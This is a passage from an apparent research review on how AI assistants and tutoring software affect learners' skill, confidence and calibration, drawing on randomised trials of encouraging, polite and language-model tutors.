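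People can also become overconfident if their confidence rises normally with practice but they learn less than usual. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how much 52 programmers learned about Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a GPT-4o assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. They all then took a quiz without AI.

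The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to it.

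Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
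| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, much like the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations might have been more curious and learned more anyway. The subgroups had only two to seven people each, so their exact ranking means little.

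*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The pattern of use was similar, with the gains concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study don't seem to have mistaken the AI's work for their own learning. Those who worked without AI reported learning more, and they did learn more. But nobody asked the programmers to predict their quiz scores, so those with AI may still have expected to do better than the 50% they scored.

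People who judge their skill by their finished work could easily misjudge it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, while students without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of those with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it.

### Koch's four variables

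Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, tries to fit much of this evidence into one model. Koch argues that AI separates four things that usually move together: the quality of people's output, their understanding of it, their assessment of their own ability, and their calibration. Output improves much more than understanding does. Because people judge their ability by their output, their self-assessment rises about as much as the output, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

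The claim about calibration follows from the other two by arithmetic. Suppose a well-calibrated learner scores 12 out of 20 alone. With an assistant she scores 17, and after a week of practising this way she can score 13 alone. If her self-assessment rises with her output,

growth in overestimation = gain in output − gain in understanding = 5 − 1 = 4.

She thinks she could score 17 by herself, which is 4 points too high. If she knows that most of the improvement comes from the assistant, she may not overestimate herself any more than before. Koch's model therefore depends heavily on whether people judge their own ability by what they produce with AI.

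Researchers have tested the gap between output and understanding more than any other part of the model. Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with this gap, as are those from a trial in Turkish schools, where students did better in practice with ChatGPT but worse in a later exam without it. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Is AI making us stupid?* that handing thinking over to AI can make it harder to acquire skills, though the risk depends on how people use it.

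The evidence that people judge themselves by the quality of their output is much weaker. Koch relies mainly on the law-school studies, in which people with ChatGPT gave higher estimates of their assisted scores, as they should have, since those scores were higher. Their estimates of what they could do alone didn't change. Koch also cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people surer of an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, but that is confidence in the AI, not in themselves. The income-prediction experiment did measure people's confidence in their own decisions, but this followed the AI's stated confidence, not the quality of what people produced.

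In the second law-school study, the group with ChatGPT was no worse calibrated than the group without it, a comparison Koch doesn't discuss.

Koch expects the problem to be smaller when people have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback. That could explain the fractions experiment, where everyone saw the correct solutions. Koch acknowledges that the existing studies each test only part of the model. In a fair test, people who have used AI for some time without feedback would predict their unaided scores and then take the test without AI.

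### What might keep people's confidence accurate

Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the law-school studies, suggests that an AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further. Koch suggests having people make their own prediction before they see the AI's reasoning. Neither tested these ideas. Paying for accuracy doesn't look promising, since people in the second law-school study still overestimated by nearly 4 points when they expected a bonus for an accurate estimate.

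Maier and colleagues tested feedback on how people used the assistant. After each fraction problem, some participants read a short AI-written note about how much help they had asked for, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding in later problems. The note didn't tell them to ask for less help. Participants who received the notes requested full answers on 13% of problems and scored 67% on the unaided test, compared with 18% and 62% for those with the ordinary assistant.

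The feedback raised people's scores by about a third of a question on a six-question test without reducing their access to the assistant, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate. Awarding fewer points for answers obtained with more help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

Klopukh found almost the reverse. In the experiment, people read passages about the natural and social sciences, then reread them, reviewed a study guide written by ChatGPT, or reviewed a similar guide with blanks to fill in. The guide with blanks reduced overconfidence, probably because people who couldn't fill a blank found out what they didn't know. It also helped them on test questions that matched the blanks, but they scored no better overall than people who reread the passages.

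The statistics student could use the same principle. After ten problems with the assistant, she could predict how many of the next five she would solve without it and then try them. If she predicts five and solves two, she will learn before the exam that she overestimated her ability.

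## What happened when tutoring software was made more encouraging?

The fairest test of encouragement compares two versions of the same tutor that differ only in how they encourage people. Researchers were building such pairs long before ChatGPT. The designers of those older programs wrote most of the messages in advance, so they could add a kind remark without changing the lesson. This is harder with a language model, because a model that becomes warmer may also make more mistakes, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

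### A tutor that reassured confused students

The AutoTutor program taught subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues describe a supportive version in *I Feel Your Pain*. It checked students' replies, faces and body movements for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and responded through an on-screen character with a matching expression and tone of voice. If a student was confused, the character might blame the difficulty of the material and then use what Bandura called verbal persuasion, saying, "Just keep going and I am sure you will get it".

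In a randomised experiment, 84 people had two half-hour sessions with either the supportive tutor or the original one. The supportive tutor helped people who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. In the first session, people who already knew more learned less with the supportive tutor than with the original. Those who had used the supportive tutor did better on later tests where they had to apply the material in new situations.

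These results are promising but fairly weak. If half of the participants counted as beginners, each tutor taught only about 21 of them. The researchers also compared the tutors across two sessions and two levels of knowledge, which gave them several chances to find a benefit. The supportive tutor combined sympathy, encouragement and facial expressions, so any of these could have helped. D'Mello and colleagues report that participants came to see the supportive tutor as more like a human, but give no results for how confident participants became in their own ability.

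A tutor that tries to remove confusion could also do harm. In two other experiments that D'Mello and colleagues describe, with 63 and 76 learners, on-screen characters deliberately contradicted each other about flaws in scientific studies. Learners who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, but the contradictions didn't help the others. Perhaps the confused learners were just paying more attention. Still, an assistant that ends a student's discomfort by giving her the answer takes away the problem that "keep going" would have left her to think about.

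### Polite corrections

Another group of researchers varied how politely a tutor corrected people. They relied on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory that people everywhere want approval and don't want to be ordered around. A blunt correction goes against both wishes.

In *The Politeness Effect*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared polite and direct advice for university students learning to use a factory simulation. A human tutor secretly watched each student and chose the advice, and the software phrased it. One group saw direct instructions such as "Save the factory now", and the other saw polite questions such as "Do you want to save the factory now?" On a test of what they had learned, the polite group averaged 19.5 points and the direct group 15.6, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (p = .040).

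However, the researchers analysed only 37 of the 51 students. They excluded, among others, students with very extreme personality profiles and students who could do the task without much help. These exclusions may have been sensible, but with so few students and a p-value so close to .05, slightly different exclusions could have changed the conclusion.

A later experiment also measured confidence. In *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, Wang and Johnson (2008) studied adult members of the public using Tactical Iraqi, a program that teaches spoken Iraqi Arabic to members of the military. Participants practised for an hour on each of two days. After a mistake, the direct version might respond, "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.' Try again." The polite version first said that the question was usually hard, then gave the same translation and suggested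 trying again together. The table shows the results for 25 people in each group.

| | Polite | Direct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in self-efficacy | 0.85 | 0.37 | .045 |
| Total quiz score | 7.1 | 6.6 | .626 |
| Spoken answers | 5.1 | 3.6 | .037 |
| Multiple-choice answers | 1.9 | 2.7 | .180 |

Politeness raised self-efficacy by about 0.6 standard deviations more than directness did, but total quiz scores differed by only about 0.14. At first sight, the polite tutor mostly made people more confident.

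The spoken answers complicate this, because the polite group scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on them. Wang and Johnson gave this result the most weight because speaking was the main purpose of the course and these were the hardest questions. But the polite group scored lower, though not significantly, on the other two types of question they compared. People also took quizzes only for the lessons they had reached, so their scores may partly reflect how far they got. At least one item in the self-efficacy questionnaire asked people how good they were at learning Iraqi Arabic compared with others, which is closer to placement than to self-efficacy.

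The best test of politeness took place in ordinary classrooms. McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011), in *Polite web-based intelligent tutors*, gave 132 high school students either polite hints, such as "Let's convert the units of the first item", or direct ones, such as "Convert the units of the first item now". The polite group did no better on an immediate or a delayed test. An earlier laboratory study had found that politeness helped students with little prior knowledge more than others, but this study did not.

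McLaren and colleagues did find a benefit among students who made the most errors while using the tutor. This is less convincing than a benefit among students who scored low beforehand would be, because the tutor's tone could have affected how many errors students made. The error-prone students in the two groups might therefore not have been comparable.

Friendly language can help in another way. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Richard Mayer and colleagues in which students remembered and applied lessons better when the text used a conversational style, such as "your lung" instead of "the lung". A later meta-analysis supported this. Nobody praised these students or told them they could succeed, so a friendly tutor that improves learning may not do so by raising self-efficacy.

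People may also tire of politeness. *Facial Expressions and Politeness Effect in Foreign Language Training System* (Wang, Johnson and Gratch, 2010) analysed videos of 46 of the people learning Arabic. From the first day to the second, people in the polite group raised the corners of their mouths less, while people in the direct group raised them more. The researchers suggest that people need less politeness as they get to know a tutor. However, they tested several facial movements, and another one involved in smiling showed no such pattern. The supportive AutoTutor, by contrast, helped beginners more in the second session than in the first. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how people would respond to an encouraging assistant they had used every day for months.

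### Companions that praised effort

An AI assistant usually can't tell how hard someone has worked, but some tutoring programs could make a reasonable guess. Wayang Outpost, a geometry tutor, estimated students' effort mainly by comparing how long they took on each step with data from thousands of earlier attempts. In *Gender Matters*, Arroyo, Woolf and colleagues (2010) tested a version in which an on-screen companion called Jane or Jake used these estimates to decide when to praise.

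The companions praised students who had tried hard, even when their answer was wrong. When a student solved a problem with little effort, the companions said it was too easy and that they hoped the next would be more challenging. They also told students that struggling with a new skill makes people smarter, and suggested that they think about their strategy. Both versions used the same problems and hints, but these messages made the teaching slightly different.

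In the experiment, 108 students from two Massachusetts high schools used the program in place of their mathematics lessons for three days. Two-thirds had a companion. Students with companions reported more confidence while they worked (p = .02), and those with Jane also reported less frustration. Students improved at mathematics overall, but those with companions didn't improve significantly more than those without.

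Confidence rose with no detectable rise in competence. But some of these students may have had too little confidence to begin with. On the test before the experiment, girls averaged 47% and boys 50%, yet girls rated their confidence at 3.1 on a six-point scale and boys at 3.8. If the girls were underestimating themselves, more confidence would have improved their calibration. Arroyo and colleagues didn't ask students to predict their scores, so we can't tell whether this happened.

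The rise in confidence is also less certain than its p-value indicates, because the program repeatedly asked students about their feelings and the analysis seems to have counted several answers from the same student as separate observations. The learning result is uncertain too. With about 100 students, the study could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

A companion might also help by changing how students work. Girls made quick guesses less often when they had one, but boys made them more often, and the difference between these effects was clear (p = .003). Boys also thought better of the program when it had no companion. Students muted Jake twice as often as Jane, so many evidently didn't want his encouragement.

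### Telling students that ability can grow

The messages about becoming smarter came from growth-mindset research. Psychologists disagree about how well growth-mindset programmes work in schools, and results are just as mixed when software delivers the message one sentence at a time.

*Addressing affective states with empathy and growth mindset* (Arroyo, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) reports the most favourable result. In a randomised study of mathematics tutoring software, a sympathetic character that stressed effort and the idea that intelligence can grow helped students learn and made them less bored and anxious. Messages that emphasised success and failure, such as "That is correct", seemed to hinder learning and increase anxiety.

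This may not contradict the research showing that corrections help people learn, because Wayang Outpost already marked answers by colouring them green or red. If the tutor in this study did something similar, a character that also told students whether they were right gave them no new information and may have made them feel judged.

A year later, *Addressing student behavior and affect with empathy and growth mindset* (Karumbaiah, Lizarralde and colleagues, 2017) reported that students who received more growth-mindset messages got more problems right on the first attempt, but scored lower on the test afterwards and valued mathematics less. Students who received more sympathetic messages were more confident.

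Growth-mindset messages were associated with better practice and worse learning, but this doesn't show that they caused either. Although the study was randomised, these results are correlations with the number of messages each student received. If the tutor sent more messages to students who worked in a certain way, those habits could explain the results. For example, Karumbaiah and colleagues found that students who received more messages about success and failure made more mistakes, but the mistakes may well have triggered the messages.

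Other experiments found no benefit. Winslow Burleson and Rosalind Picard gave 61 children aged 11 to 13 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs one at a time. According to D'Mello and colleagues, a character told some of the children that the mind is like a muscle that gets stronger with effort, and told others only about the task. The messages made no significant difference to perseverance, frustration or motivation. A further analysis suggested that girls became less frustrated when the character both encouraged them and copied their expressions, but it compared groups of only seven or eight children.

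In another experiment covered by the same review, Andallaza and Rodrigo added motivational messages to a mathematics tutor and tested it on 80 learners. The messages didn't improve learning, but the learners preferred the version that had them.

Software can also encourage effort by rewarding it. Eleanor O'Rourke and colleagues tested this in *Brain Points* (2014), a study of about 15,000 children playing Refraction, an online fractions game. One version gave children "brain points" for effort, trying new strategies and making gradual progress. Children with this version played longer, used more strategies and persisted more after difficulties than children with the ordinary version, and more of the weaker players kept going.

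The study included so many children that its finding on persistence is much more reliable than most of the results above. It supports the part of Bandura's theory in which encouragement leads to more practice. But the study measured how the children played, not how well they could do fractions without the game, so it doesn't show whether the extra practice taught them anything.

### An AI that gave human tutors better questions

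Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, used a language model to advise human tutors. During live mathematics tutoring by text chat, it suggested three replies, which the tutor could choose from, edit or ask it to replace. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, researchers tested it between March and May 2024 with 1,000 primary school pupils, randomly assigned to tutors with or without the tool.

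Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to 9 points for pupils of less experienced or lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool were 10 points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while tutors without it relied more on generic encouragement.

The researchers randomised access to the tool, not the amount of praise, and the tool also changed how tutors taught, so less empty praise may not be the reason the pupils learned more. A pupil who has to explain why she added the denominators of two fractions may notice her own mistake, and her answer shows the tutor what to correct. She might learn just as much if the tutor wrote "Great work! How did you get that?" Tutors may also have offered encouragement when they couldn't think of a useful question, in which case the praise was a sign of weaker teaching and not its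 cause.

To separate the effects of questions and praise, researchers would have to randomise them independently, so that some pupils got both, some got one and some got neither. The trial does suggest that replacing a question with praise has a downside. If a tutor has time for one short message and sends "You're doing so well!", the tutor misses the chance to find out what the pupil is thinking.

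### Language-model tutors

AI tutors can write encouragement to fit each student, but researchers have often tested the whole tutor rather than the encouragement alone. In *Learning Outcomes, Cognitive Load, and Interaction Patterns in Generative AI-Supported Elementary Mathematics*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues studied a tutor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that was instructed to give positive feedback and to offer hints before answers. Twenty-one fifth graders in Taiwan used it for about 40 minutes, and their average score on a short test about common multiples rose from 29% to 60%.

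That is a large improvement, but the study had no comparison group, and 40 minutes of practice with hints would probably have helped without any encouragement. When Kuo and colleagues analysed the tutor's replies, they found that encouragement was closely mixed with hints, questions and feedback. That may be good teaching, but it makes it impossible to tell how much the encouragement contributed.

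Randomised trials solve this problem only if they vary the encouragement. Chen and colleagues summarise five randomised studies of feedback from language models, but none compared an encouraging tone with a neutral one. The studies varied whether students received AI feedback at all, whether it was tailored to their answers, or whether the feedback came from AI or a teacher.

One of the five shows why such a comparison would be useful. Meyer and colleagues asked 459 secondary school students to revise an English essay, either with feedback from GPT-3.5 or with only a general instruction to revise. The feedback raised students' motivation for future writing by 0.36 standard deviations. Their next essay, on a new topic, was better by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. We don't know whether the tone or the advice raised their motivation, or whether they would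 have written more over the following months.

The closest experiment with a current model is Naveed and Fain's email study, but it didn't test what people could write alone. Bo and colleagues also compared two versions of one model, but their agreeable chatbot gave worse corrections, so the versions also differed in how well they taught.

A better experiment could copy the design of Yeager and colleagues' study of high-expectations notes. A model would write one explanation of a student's mistake, and the software would then add an encouraging sentence for some students and a neutral one for others. All the students would later take a test without the tutor.

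### Which learners did encouragement help?

Beginners seem to benefit more than more knowledgeable learners. The supportive AutoTutor helped people with little knowledge and held back those who knew more, at least at first. In the factory experiment, politeness raised the scores of the 28 students with no engineering background from 14.1 to 18.8, but made little difference to the nine engineering students.

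Beginners make more mistakes, so they receive more comments from a tutor. Students who rarely need help see few comments and will hardly notice whether the tutor is polite. Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit of politeness among students who received at least 20 comments, but not among those who received fewer.

These comparisons are much less reliable than they look. Suppose a researcher splits a sample into equal groups of beginners and experts to test whether encouragement helps one group more. Each group has half as many people, and the estimate is the difference between two uncertain effects, so its margin of error is twice that of the effect in the whole sample. Measuring the difference equally precisely would take four times as many people. Most of these experiments had barely enough people to detect a large overall effect. In the biggest of the politeness studies, students with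 little prior knowledge gained nothing extra.

There is even less evidence about anxious and confident learners. The girls who used Wayang Outpost began with less confidence than the boys, and the companions significantly raised the girls' confidence when the researchers analysed them separately. But the effects on girls and boys did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that encouragement does more for the confidence of people who lack it. In the factory experiment, students who preferred indirect help scored 20.4 with the polite tutor and 13.0 with the direct one, but there were only 13 of these students, and preferring indirect help isn't the same as being anxious.

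A tutor can also respond to doubt with information instead of reassurance. In another experiment that D'Mello and colleagues review, a spoken physics tutor monitored students' voices for uncertainty. When a student gave the right answer but sounded unsure, the tutor explained the point further or asked more questions. This seems a good response to justified doubt, because a student who guessed correctly needs an explanation more than a compliment. Among 72 learners, those who received this treatment learned slightly more than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software often failed to detect uncertainty, so many unsure students never got the extra explanation.

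## Do AI tutors raise skill and confidence together?

Trials of AI tutors can show whether students become more able, more confident, or both, but they can't isolate the effect of encouragement because they test the whole tutor. A good tutor should raise both, because a student who has learned to solve a problem has good reason to feel more confident that she can solve the next one.

### High practice scores and a disappointing exam

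*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known trial. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

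All students could use their textbooks and notes during practice. Some classes also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving the answer. The table shows the results from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, after adjusting for differences such as students' previous grades.

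| | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought they did on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | No worse than the comparison group |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | Better than the comparison group |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but barely changed exam scores. Its true effect on exam scores was probably between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 2, so students who used it learned little or nothing extra.

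Students with GPT Tutor nevertheless believed they had done significantly better on the exam. They had taken it alone, so they were misjudging their unaided performance. The law-school studies by Fernandes and colleagues didn't find this mistake. The mistake fits Koch's idea that people judge their ability by what they produce with AI. But the students also knew they had a special tutor, and some may have assumed it had helped.

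The students with GPT Base didn't feel more confident than the others, but they judged their own performance less accurately. If their estimates of their scores matched the comparison group's while their actual scores were 5.4 points lower, they overestimated themselves by 5.4 points more, because they had learned less and hadn't noticed.

When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But these errors don't seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Students did much worse in practice on problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong, yet its reasoning errors, the most common kind, had no clear effect on the matching exam questions.

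Bastani and colleagues think the students learned less because they let GPT Base do the work. In each session, about half to two-thirds of their first messages about a problem asked for the answer or just repeated the question. By the fourth session, the most common first message to GPT Tutor was the student's own attempt at an answer. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, but if this explanation is right, the added accuracy would mainly improve the practice scores.

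Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", so other tutors might teach better. The exam also came straight after the practice, and the trial didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

### Tutors that did raise test scores

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard got a much better result with a tutor designed for an introductory physics course. They compared it with active-learning classes, in which students work on problems instead of only listening to a lecture. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students averaged 4.4 on a test after learning with the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The education news site MindShift reports that the trial had fewer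 than 200 students and that they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. If both reports are right, the average score before the lesson was about 2.8 or higher.

The students also reported feeling more engaged and more motivated to learn with the tutor, but this doesn't show that they felt more confident about solving physics problems alone. The two conditions also differed in several ways, since students used the tutor in their dorms and attended the class in person. Some may have felt more engaged because they could stop and think, or because nobody was watching.

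*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the UK trial, which compared AI tutoring with human tutoring among 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools that used Eedi's mathematics website. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a hint written in advance. The others chatted with a tutor, and the website randomly selected whether a human wrote the messages or Google's LearnLM model drafted them for a human to check. The human tutors approved about 76% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed.

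| Share of students who… | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is the better measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new unit. Its differences are much smaller. Human tutoring beat hints by about 26 percentage points on the question students had just discussed, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. A student who judged her progress by how often she corrected her mistakes with a tutor's help would overestimate how much she had learned.

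Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next topic than students with human tutors, but the researchers' estimate ranges from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers asked students how helpful the support was, not how confident they felt. Only 27 answered, rating tutoring 3.9 out of 5 and hints 3.6. The sample and the difference are both too small to mean much.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. They all used the same mathematics website, which had short videos, practice problems, immediate marking and worked solutions. Some students, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor beside each problem that guided them without giving direct answers. The researchers separately randomised whether students had to get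 three answers in a row right before moving on. About a week later, the students took a short test on the topic they had practised and one they hadn't.

Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer problems, but they got more of them right and were more likely to succeed on the next attempt after a mistake. The effects a week later were modest. Among students who had to get three problems right in a row, those with the AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question that matched their first exercise. This difference was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the gain from practising the topic at all. The AI made essentially no difference on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, which makes it more likely that the 3 points came from learning during the session.

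The three-in-a-row rule also shows how a student might misjudge what she has learned. It raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on the test a week later. Three correct answers in a row look like the mastery experiences that Bandura expected to build self-efficacy. If students took them as proof that they had learned the topic, many probably became more confident in a skill they had not kept a week later. The main results cover practice and test scores, not confidence, so this is a guess.

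### Equal confidence but unequal learning in Berlin

A smaller experiment measured both skill and confidence. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, asked 334 university students in Berlin to study an extract from an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then take a 25-question test without the book or any AI. One group had only the textbook. A second could also question a tutor based on GPT-4 throughout, and a third had to read for 10 minutes before using it. After the test, the students estimated how many questions they had got right, and the researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

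The researchers expected the third group to do best, because reading first should stop students from relying on the AI too early. The table shows the differences from the textbook-only group in standard deviations, adjusted for an earlier test and for students' estimates of their scores on it.

| | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| AI available throughout | +0.34 | +0.20 |
| AI available after 10 minutes | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.22 |

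Both groups with the AI gained about the same amount of confidence, but only the group with unlimited access clearly learned more. Fischer and colleagues conclude that students with unlimited access were slightly underconfident relative to their gains, while those who had to wait were somewhat overconfident.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The gap between 0.13 and 0.22 is smaller than the margin of error of either figure, and the difference in learning between the two AI groups was itself only marginally significant (p = .066). The two columns also use different units, since a standard deviation of estimated scores may not equal the same number of questions as a standard deviation of actual scores. The study does give some evidence that confidence was a poor guide to which arrangement taught more, because students' estimates of how well they did gave no basis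 for choosing between the two.

The students were also wrong about how best to use the tutor. Those with only the textbook thought it best to read for about 17 of the 25 minutes before asking an AI anything. Students with unlimited access did best, and they read for less than six minutes on average before their first question. They asked more questions as the session went on, while the students who had to wait asked many as soon as they could and fewer later. Perhaps it helps to clear up a confusing sentence before reading the next page.

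Unlimited access helped in Berlin and did harm in Turkey, probably because the students had different incentives. The Turkish students had to hand in problems for a grade, so copying an answer earned them credit immediately. The Berlin students could get explanations from the tutor, but they had nothing to hand in and could earn money only by knowing the material when the test began.

### Studies that measured self-efficacy

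Only a few trials of AI tutors have measured self-efficacy itself, and not just how well students thought a test had gone.

*AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a field experiment in which an AI tutor had no statistically significant effect on students' interest, self-efficacy, engagement or achievement. The experiment included about 450 undergraduates, some taking a course in person and others online, and lasted a semester, much longer than most of these studies. The tutor drew its answers from approved material. The researchers surveyed and tested the students before and after.

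This is useful evidence that providing an AI tutor isn't enough to transform a course, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. If half of the students had the tutor, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so the trial might well have missed a change as large as the drop in exam scores in Turkey. Students can also ignore the tutor over a semester, and those without it may have used ChatGPT on their own.

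Cen, Aleven and colleagues measured self-efficacy more precisely in *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (2026), a study of American ninth graders learning about linear graphs. The tutor marks each step and offers hints, and is an older kind of program than a chatbot. Each student practised one topic with the program and another on paper, for about 40 minutes each. Students rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that they could do specific things, such as choosing the numbers to put along an axis, on a questionnaire that followed Bandura's guidelines.

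The students learned about half a standard deviation more with the tutor than on paper, but the tutor didn't raise their self-efficacy significantly more than paper did. The students may have judged their ability cautiously, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Missing answers left only 54 of the 97 students in the analysis, and the results are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage for the tutor to an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations. The students also filled in the second questionnaire after finishing both topics, so success with one could have made them more confident about the other.

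Students with lower self-efficacy at the start learned more, whichever way they practised. A student one standard deviation less confident than another gained about 0.28 standard deviations more. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bandura, who expected confident people to try harder and persist longer. All the students had to practise for the same 40 minutes in class, so low confidence was unlikely to keep anyone from starting. It might have mattered more if the practice had been optional homework.

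Cen and colleagues suggest that the confident students may have known more already and so had less to learn, although the link between self-efficacy and scores on the first test was weak and not significant. The confident students may also have taken less care, as Vancouver would predict. The doubtful students learned well while still doubting themselves. Nobody encouraged the students, so the study doesn't show that raising the doubtful ones' confidence would have helped them.

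Among students with low self-efficacy, those who liked the tutor gained more from it than those who didn't. Oddly, the reverse was true of paper practice, where students who disliked it gained more than those who liked it. The study included 54 students and collected their opinions after the tests, so this finding needs replicating before teachers use it to decide how each student should practise.

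### Surer of the homework than of themselves

In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) studied a tutor for an American university course in which students learn to write mathematical proofs. The tutor had a chatbot and a separate feature that highlighted problems in students' written proofs. The researchers randomly assigned students to get the tutor either between the first and second midterms or after the second. While only the first group had the tutor, it averaged 99.6% on homework and the other group averaged 96.6%. The two groups' exam results did not differ significantly. Both groups' homework scores were so high that the tutor had little room to improve them.

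The researchers also interviewed 19 students who had used the tutor. Eleven said it hadn't significantly changed their confidence in their mathematical skills, and seven said it had raised it slightly. One said it might have made them "more confident in the solution that I submitted" but wasn't sure it had made them more confident in their own abilities. This student distinguished assisted performance from competence, which the students who used GPT Tutor in Turkey seem not to have done.

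The students were recalling how their confidence had changed, and the researchers didn't interview any students without the tutor for comparison. Still, the answers suggest that university students don't automatically take credit for work an AI has checked. Some used the tutor like a spellchecker, to look over proofs they had already written.

Another student felt "less hopeless" and more willing to start a problem, knowing that help was there. Bandura would expect this confidence to be valuable, but it could depend on the tutor's presence. A student who thinks "I can do this if I can ask" may get through her homework but lose that confidence in an exam, where she can't ask.

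Students with lower self-efficacy used the chatbot more, and students who used it more did worse on the third midterm, even after allowing for their earlier exam scores. Chen and colleagues point out that students may have used the chatbot more because they were already struggling. On the final exam, weeks later, the link with chatbot use was no longer significant, and students with low self-efficacy who used the proof feature more did better. Relying on either result would be unwise until a study randomly assigns students to the two features.

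### Does higher motivation mean more learning?

Studies that only ask students how they feel tend to give more favourable results. In *AI Boosts Motivation with Guidance, Steady Use and Self-Efficacy*, Wang describes a University of Alabama team's forthcoming review of 71 studies. The review found that generative AI had moderate positive effects on motivation and engagement, on average. The effects were larger when students used the AI regularly, when teachers guided them, and when students kept control over how they used it.

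Wang doesn't say how many of the 71 studies also tested what students could do without AI, so the average can't show whether the more motivated students learned more. Wang is cautious about the quality of the evidence and warns that AI may just make tasks easier in the moment.

The timing of questions about motivation could matter a great deal. Wang cites a study of more than 3,500 people who did better on tasks when they worked with AI. Once they no longer had the AI, they reported less interest in the work and more boredom. A survey taken while students still have the AI could miss this. Wang thinks such results suggest that relying on AI can reduce people's confidence in their own abilities, but people can be bored by a task without doubting that they can do it. Someone may resent having to write an email by herself and still be quite sure she can.

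*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is more worrying for Bandura's theory, in which confidence leads to learning through persistence. If AI help makes people give up sooner when they work alone, even a student whose confidence has grown may practise less.

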